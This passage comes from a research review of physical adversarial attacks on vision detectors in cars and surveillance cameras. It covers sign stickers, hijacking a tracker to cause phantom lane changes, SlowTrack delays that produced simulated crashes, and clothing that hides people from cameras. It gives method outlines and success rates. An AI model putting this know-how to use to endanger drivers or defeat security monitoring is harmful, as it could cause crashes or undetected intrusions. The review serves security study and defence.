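| Stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

The Faster R-CNN figures may overstate how well the attack transfers. The Faster R-CNN implementation drops boxes with a confidence below 80 percent by default, while Eykholt and colleagues give thresholds of 10 and 25 percent for YOLOv2. Faster R-CNN could therefore recognise a sign with 70 percent confidence and still count as fooled.

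They also made stickers that YOLOv2 detected as stop signs when stuck to a wall or cupboard. Within 3 metres, the stickers worked in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video.

### Tests on commercial cars

The stop-sign experiments used detectors that anyone can download. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested a commercial car and reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled its sign recognition in real driving. Success on one car is only weak evidence that the attack would work on others.

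Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three attacks that had transferred between computer vision models in earlier research: the one by Eykholt and colleagues, one from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and FTE, a 2022 attack that had also fooled one commercial car. They computed each attack on the one-stage YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car past each printed sign three times at 5 mph.

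| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Overall, 6.7 percent of the combinations worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent in the original papers. But the figures measure different things, because the original papers mostly counted video frames, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it.

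Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. That car was more vulnerable to these two attacks than the research models in the original papers were. One attack's perturbation was computed on YOLOv5 and the other's on Faster R-CNN, so neither design was a better starting point for the attacker.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. The attacks might also work differently at normal road speeds.

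### Which detectors do commercial cars use?

There is little public information about whether commercial cars use one-stage or two-stage detectors. Wang and colleagues describe commercial sign-recognition systems as closed-source and know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them. The detector type can't be inferred from the tests either, because perturbations generated with both types fooled the same car.

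Researchers use public models as stand-ins for the detectors in cars on the road. *Seeing isn't Believing* uses YOLOv3 to represent one-stage detectors and Faster R-CNN to represent two-stage ones. Results for these models show what can go wrong with each design, but not how many cars have the same weakness.

### When a car keeps signs in memory

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

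To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. To invent one, it has to work only once, for long enough to enter the memory. If the approach has m segments, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in segment i with probability f_i, the overall chances are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

inventing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

If an approach has five independent segments and a patch has a 50 percent chance of working in each, hiding an object succeeds in 3 percent of approaches and inventing one in 97 percent. If the patch instead works either for the whole approach or not at all, both rates are 50 percent.

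Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to outdoor measurements. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign in 57 percent of frames on average, but in only 10 percent at distances of 5 to 10 metres. Wang and colleagues calculated that it would succeed in 6.6 percent of approaches to the sign. For the attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing*, they calculated success rates of 45 percent for hiding a sign and 88 percent for making the detector report one that wasn't there.

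Wang and colleagues suggest that storing stop signs in memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on commercial cars. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because the one car they fooled has such a memory and the one car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public models may matter more.

They also tested only attacks that hide signs, which are harder when the car remembers signs it has already detected. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier real-world attacks that showed phantom objects for a split second to a Tesla and to the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. A second stage could help against such attacks if it rejects a false sign before the car stores it.

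### How tracking absorbs errors

Trackers also tolerate brief detection errors. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common configuration for a 30-frames-per-second camera, in which the tracker starts to follow an object after 6 consecutive detections and drops it after 60 consecutive frames without one.

To erase an object that the tracker already follows, an attack must therefore hide it for two seconds without a break, or 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that this takes a success rate of at least 98 percent per frame, but even that may not be enough. If frames are independent, a 98 percent rate gives the attack a 30 percent chance (0.98⁶⁰) of hiding the object in all 60 frames, and a 90 percent chance requires a rate of 99.8 percent.

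Jia and colleagues write that no existing attack was this reliable. But the signs in the ShapeShifter drive-by tests avoided detection as stop signs in at least 99.8 percent of frames, although the car was moving slowly and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

The 98 percent figure also doesn't apply to an object that the tracker has never followed. Suppose a patch hides an object in 72.5 percent of frames from the moment the object comes into view. If frames are independent, the chance of detecting it in all of the next six frames is 0.275⁶, or about 1 in 2,300, so the tracker might never start to follow it. In practice, detections tend to cluster at distances where the patch works poorly, which makes six in a row much more likely.

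### Hijacking a track

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's tolerance. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that removes an object's real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and infers that the object is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the track may have drifted too far to match the real object.

This can cause two kinds of accident. In the first, a parked car can seem to pull out in front of the victim, and this false track can last two seconds and trigger an emergency stop. In the second, the car ahead can seem to leave the lane. The tracker then needs six frames to pick up the real car again, and at 50 km/h the victim travels 2.8 metres in that time.

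On 20 driving videos, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames, it succeeded almost every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. The more successful attack depends on removing and moving boxes, and earlier tests gave little sign that a detector's second stage prevents either.

### Delaying the tracker

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the tracker's memory to cause delay. The attack creates phantom boxes in one region of the image until the tracker starts to follow them, then moves to the next region. It returns to each region before the tracker deletes the tracks there, so the tracks build up even if the system limits the number of boxes per frame.

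Ma and colleagues compared SlowTrack with Phantom Sponges and Overload, which target NMS. The times below are for YOLOv5 with a simple tracker on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The crash rates are averages over four combinations of detector and tracker and two traffic situations, with ten simulated drives for each:

| Attack | Time per frame | Distance at 50 km/h | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 21 ms | 0.3 m | 0% |
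| Phantom Sponges | 199 ms | 2.8 m | 20% |
| Overload | 411 ms | 5.7 m | 41% |
| SlowTrack | 1,082 ms | 15.0 m | 95% |

The simulated car ran Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. There were two situations, one in which another vehicle changed lanes and one in which two vehicles met at a junction with stop signs. SlowTrack's crash rate is 70 percent in the paper's introduction but averages 95 percent in its detailed results. The two earlier attacks together average about 30 percent.

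These crash rates are weaker evidence than they look. Ma and colleagues measured the delays separately and then added them to the simulated car, so the car never processed attacked images. The rates also don't rise consistently with delay. With the slowest tracker, Phantom Sponges delayed the system by about 2.5 seconds but caused crashes in only 40 to 50 percent of drives. With a different tracker, SlowTrack caused crashes in 80 to 90 percent of drives with a delay of 0.6 seconds. SlowTrack also requires the attacker to have full knowledge of the detector, and Ma and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack would work in the physical world.

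*SlowPerception* (2024) tested a similar idea physically, by filming from the viewpoint of a moving car. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. The tracker caused 99 percent of the delay and NMS 1 percent, so switching to an NMS-free detector would hardly have helped, as the TrackFlood results also suggest.

### From tracking to braking

Even when an object disappears from the tracker, the car doesn't always crash, because it may already be braking or the object may reappear in time. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three object-hiding attacks on four detectors in a complete system with tracking, planning and control. It found that design limitations kept the attacks from reliably causing accidents or traffic violations, and proposed SysAdv, a stronger attack that takes the rest of the system into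 account.

Defences need the same kind of test. Wu and colleagues tested AdROD on images and in a driving simulator, where they checked whether a car could still stop at a sign with an adversarial patch.

### Cameras combined with lidar

Many driving systems combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A printed pattern changes what the camera records but not the shape that lidar measures, so an attacker who wants to fool both has to change an object's appearance and its shape.

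In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) searched for pedestrian-like figures that do this. A language model edited text descriptions of a figure's shape and clothing, and other models turned each description into a 3D object. Software then inserted the object into recorded camera images and lidar data, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car. The search used only the boxes and confidence scores from two detectors, the camera-only YOLOv10 and MambaFusion, which combined camera and lidar. Each search ran for 100 rounds.

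The table shows how often each detector missed the figure, in percent, averaged over 50 recorded moments and four viewing angles:

| Figure | YOLOv10 | MambaFusion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Optimised against YOLOv10 only | 78 | 23 | 20 |
| Optimised against MambaFusion only | 15 | 87 | 14 |
| Optimised against both | 68 | 96 | 64 |

Using two detectors helped when the attack targeted only one of them. When figures were optimised against YOLOv10 alone, MambaFusion missed them only slightly more often than ordinary figures. When the search targeted both detectors, most of this protection disappeared. The figures also transferred to other models. With BEVFusion in place of MambaFusion, both detectors missed them in 66 percent of cases.

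The test took place entirely in software, and MambaFusion missed a fifth of the ordinary figures even without an attack. This may mean that the simulated lidar data differed from the model's training data, in which case the 96 percent overstates the threat from a real object. An attacker would also have to build the figure and place it in the road.

The car's response also depends on how it combines the two outputs. If it brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, it would miss fewer pedestrians, reacting to 36 percent of the figures optimised against both detectors and 99 percent of the ordinary ones. But it would also brake for every phantom that either detector reports, so it would make more unnecessary stops.

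## What does this mean for surveillance?

A fixed camera can film the same person in hundreds of frames, and an investigator can later search the recording with a different detector. A pattern that hides someone in most frames may therefore not prevent their detection. Printed patterns and clothing have hidden people from both one-stage and two-stage detectors. Faster R-CNN often resisted these attacks better than YOLO models did, but the comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the second stage.

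### How a fixed camera differs from a car

Surveillance can usually tolerate longer delays than driving. During a one-second delay, a walking intruder moves about 1.4 metres, while a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. The Overload attack raised YOLOv5s's time per image to 218 ms on a small computer, but at that speed the detector would still process about 46 images of a person who stays in view for ten seconds.

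Speed matters more when one computer serves many cameras. Fifty cameras at five frames per second produce 250 images per second, which leaves 4 ms for each. The medium RF-DETR takes 4.4 ms on a T4 graphics card, so one card could almost keep up. The original Faster R-CNN took 198 ms on its older card, which is just fast enough for one of these cameras.

Recorded video allows much slower analysis. A camera running at 25 frames per second records 2.16 million frames a day. At 198 ms per frame, processing them all would take about five days, but checking one frame per second of video would take less than five hours.

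People also tend to appear small in surveillance footage. The surveillance camera in the *AdvSerial* tests records 1920 by 1080 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 87.6 degrees. At 30 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 57 pixels high, or about 19 if the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide. Resolution and accuracy on small objects are therefore better reasons to choose a detector than its number of stages.

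Shrinking the image also weakens the attacker's pattern. A 40 cm patch at 30 metres is only about 4 pixels wide afterwards. Shrinking removes fine detail first (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*). Their patch relied more on coarse detail, which raised success against YOLOv3 by about 4 percentage points for small and medium-sized people. But they counted anyone below 30 percent of the image height as small, and the person at 30 metres fills only 5 percent.

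### Cardboard, posters and shirts

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tested a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that a person holds in front of their body. They used YOLOv2's own detections without a patch as the correct answers, so recall started at 100 percent by definition. In digital tests, it fell to 26 percent with the best patch and to 87 percent with random noise. They also filmed a printed patch, which seemed to work well if the person held it in the right position, but they didn't measure how often it worked. They reported that their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

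In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu and colleagues tested attacks on both detector designs digitally, with posters, and with clothing. In the digital tests, a patch trained on YOLOv2 reduced average precision for people to 21.5 percent on a Faster R-CNN with several feature maps. A patch trained on that Faster R-CNN reduced it only to 23.5 percent.

With the posters, however, the same Faster R-CNN lost only a little accuracy in the 630 photographs that Wu and colleagues took at 15 locations. The YOLOv2 patch worked poorly when they held it upside down, so its effect depended on the exact pattern and not just on its colours or the area it covered.

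The clothing test used 360 photographs taken at ten locations. Sweatshirts printed with patterns designed to fool YOLOv2 hid the wearer from it about half the time, but the patterns transferred poorly to other detectors. FCOS, a one-stage detector, was the most vulnerable to posters but resisted the clothing well.

To find out why printed patterns lose strength, Wu and colleagues photographed paper printouts of people "dressed" in paper patches. The printouts worked only slightly better than the posters, although they involved no fabric or moving bodies. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss came from the camera's processing, pixelation and compression.

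Moving fabric causes a further loss. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found that the patch by Thys and colleagues succeeded only 18 percent of the time when printed on a T-shirt. Their own pattern accounted for the way cloth bends as a person moves. The table compares its success rates with those from *AdvSerial*, in percent:

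| Study | Detector | Digital | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 74 | 57 |
| Xu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 61 | 47 |
| *AdvSerial* | YOLOv5 | 90 | 75 |

All three rates were 14 to 17 points lower in the worn tests than in the digital tests. The T-shirts were less effective against Faster R-CNN than against YOLOv2, but other clothing patterns did not show a consistent advantage for two-stage detectors. In the digital tests in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), average precision fell from 100 percent to 36 for YOLOv2, 42 for Faster R-CNN, 49 for Mask R-CNN and 51 for YOLOv3.

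Success rates from different physical tests are hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that such tests are often unsystematic and that success rates over video frames don't allow a fair comparison of patches. In the more uniform simulated tests by Lian and colleagues, attacks reduced average recall for people by less than 20 percent. Some patterns made people easier to detect, perhaps because the patterns were eye-catching.

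### TriPatch: from YOLO to Faster R-CNN and back

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, introduced TriPatch, which attacks confidence, box position and NMS together. They trained patches on seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, then tested each patch on all eight. The table shows some of the mAP scores, in percent, on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs:

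| Patch trained on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 37.2 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 44.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.1 | 18.9 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 34.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.3 | 33.3 | 7.4 | 25.7 | 34.9 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.3 | 31.6 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 32.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.2 | 36.9 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 28.4 |

The columns here are the attacked detectors. The original table labels them the other way round, but the paper's text and the pattern of the results support this reading.

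Faster R-CNN kept the highest score against every YOLO patch in the table, but YOLOv4 came close. On COCO, the ranking depended on the attack. Patches trained on the same model they attacked reduced Faster R-CNN to 8.3 percent and YOLOv4 to 11.3 percent. The YOLO models also differed more from one another than YOLOv4 did from Faster R-CNN, so these results are weak evidence that the second stage gives an advantage.

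The scores probably overstate the effect of the patterns. Yan and colleagues treated the detections on clean images as 100 percent and reported no result for a plain patch. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a grey patch alone removed a large share of detections. Yan and colleagues also tested printed patches only 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, which is closer to the range of a door entry camera than of a street camera.

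### AdvSerial: cameras above the street

*AdvSerial* covers more realistic distances. Its outdoor camera was 5 metres above the ground and filmed people in patterned clothing walking 5 to 30 metres away. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR remained more reliable than the YOLO models at close range, but they also deteriorated at medium and long range. *AdvSerial* attributes Faster R-CNN's advantage to its region proposals. However, the Faster R-CNN it tested needs 180 billion operations per image, while the small YOLOv5 needs only 7.7 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proposals.

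The paper also tested YOLOv10, which runs without NMS. It gives no recall for people in ordinary clothing, so the best available reference is the recall under seven older patterns, in percent. All the patterns were trained on YOLOv2:

| Detector | NMS | Six older patterns | AdvReal, the strongest older pattern | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, nano | yes | 92–98 | 83 | 64 |
| YOLOv10, nano | no | 93–98 | 86 | 67 |

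Recall was 19 points lower with AdvSerial than with AdvReal on both detectors, so the figures don't support the claim in *AdvSerial* that its advantage over other patterns is larger on YOLOv10. The paper attributes the larger advantage to YOLOv10 having no redundant boxes to compensate for a suppressed one.

The person's movements also affected detection. In ten videos, YOLOv5 detected people in ordinary clothing in every frame. For people in AdvSerial clothing, the detection rate was 9 percent when standing, 16 percent when running and 36 percent when walking. Arm and leg movements hide parts of the pattern and expose more of the body.

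*AdvSerial* recommends pointing cameras down by more than 45 degrees because the head and shoulders then cover part of the pattern. But in its own simulation, the attack succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time at angles up to 60 degrees and fell to 57 percent only between 80 and 90 degrees. Its advice to use several cameras with overlapping views has better support, because the patterns trained on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 almost never worked from some angles behind the person.

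### From missed frames to an unseen person

Suppose a person in AdvSerial clothing walks through a camera's view for ten seconds. At 25 frames per second, the detector gets 250 chances to find them. If it has a 35.6 percent chance in each frame and the frames are independent, the probability that it misses all of them is

(1 − 0.356)²⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁸

This calculation is far too optimistic for the operator. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, light and background, so the detector tends to repeat its mistakes. A rough correction treats each second as one independent chance, with all 25 frames in it giving the same result. The next table shows the probability that the detector never finds the person:

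| Assumption | Walking, detected in 35.6% of frames | Standing, detected in 8.7% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 250 independent frames | practically zero | 1 in 8 billion |
| 10 independent seconds | 1.2% | 40% |
| Every frame gives the same result | 64% | 91% |

Errors can also persist for a whole visit. Suppose the pattern hides the person in every frame of 30 percent of visits, perhaps because of the light or the person's route, and the detector finds the person in 51 percent of the frames from the other visits. The average over all frames is still about 36 percent, as in the table, but the person now goes unseen in 30 percent of visits. Researchers would therefore also need to report how many complete visits passed without a detection.

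Many systems require several detections before they raise an alarm. Under the rule described for trackers in cars, which requires six consecutive detections, the walking person would have only a 28 percent chance of starting a track in 250 frames if errors were independent. If errors come in one-second blocks, one second in which the detector finds the person is enough, and the chance rises to 99 percent. Clustered errors therefore help the operator when the system needs a run of detections, although they help the attacker when a single detection triggers the alarm.

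*AdvSerial* measured such clusters in a simulation of a road junction. On YOLOv2, the longest run of missed frames was typically about 11 (roughly half a second at 25 frames per second) and at most about 29 (roughly 1.2 seconds). Trackers could lose people for longer. The longest loss rose from 10 to 74 frames with DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 with ByteTrack, but stayed at 13 with QDTrack, which also compares people's appearance over time.

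### Searching the recording again

An attacker who wants to stay hidden in a recording may have to fool detectors that didn't exist when it was made. For example, the newer YOLOv12 still found most people wearing the AdvSerial pattern trained on YOLOv2. Searching the recording again with a different detector could therefore find many of the people the first one missed. Faster R-CNN can be useful for this second search, even if it is no more robust in general, because patterns trained on YOLO models often work less well on it.

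Searching recorded video later with a second detector may also miss the intruder, because an attacker could train one pattern against both detectors, as Xu and colleagues proposed for YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. A later search also can't stop an intruder who has already left, and it requires the operator to keep the video itself, not just the list of detections.

Many cameras that work at night record heat as well as visible light. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* warns that results for visible light alone may be weak evidence about such systems. It also describes patterns and clothing designed to fool both kinds of sensor.

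### False alarms

Studies of person-hiding patterns mostly measure missed people, so they provide little evidence about false detections. Even rare false detections add up on a camera that runs continuously. At 25 frames per second, a detector that wrongly reports a person in one frame out of 10,000 produces 216 false detections per camera per day. Requiring several detections in a row removes isolated errors, but the detector may mistake a coat on a hook for a person in every frame. If an operator tells the system to ignore that area, it will also miss real people there.

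An attacker could deliberately cause false alarms. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* notes that phantom boxes can flood a system or distract its operators. If the operators then raise the confidence threshold, a real person can more easily go undetected. A second stage might reject some phantoms, as the argument about two filters suggests, but none of the person-hiding studies above tested this on surveillance video.

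The tracker can also confuse two people's identities. In the *AdvSerial* tests, the average number of identity switches rose from 1.0 to 1.8 with DeepSORT and from 1.0 to 2.1 with ByteTrack. A search for one person's movements could then return part of someone else's route.

### Security and privacy

Thys and colleagues warn that intruders could get past a security camera by holding up a patch. Yan and colleagues describe missed pedestrians as a threat to public security, and *AdvSerial* presents its attack as a way to test whether roadside and city cameras are ready for such threats.

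Others see hiding from automated surveillance as a way to protect privacy. The artist Adam Harvey, for example, designed hairstyles and make-up to block face detection in the 2010 project CV Dazzle. On this view, people filmed without their consent should have some way to avoid automatic identification and tracking, and research into detectors' weaknesses can help them.

The patterns tested so far suit an intruder better than someone who wants everyday privacy. An intruder may need to pass only one camera and may be able to find out which detector it uses, while a person crossing a city has to avoid detection by many unknown systems. Even if that person has a 90 percent chance of evading each of 20 cameras, and the results are independent, the chance of evading all of them is only 12 percent. The clothing also doesn't hide its wearer from a human watching the video, and a conspicuous pattern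 may attract attention.
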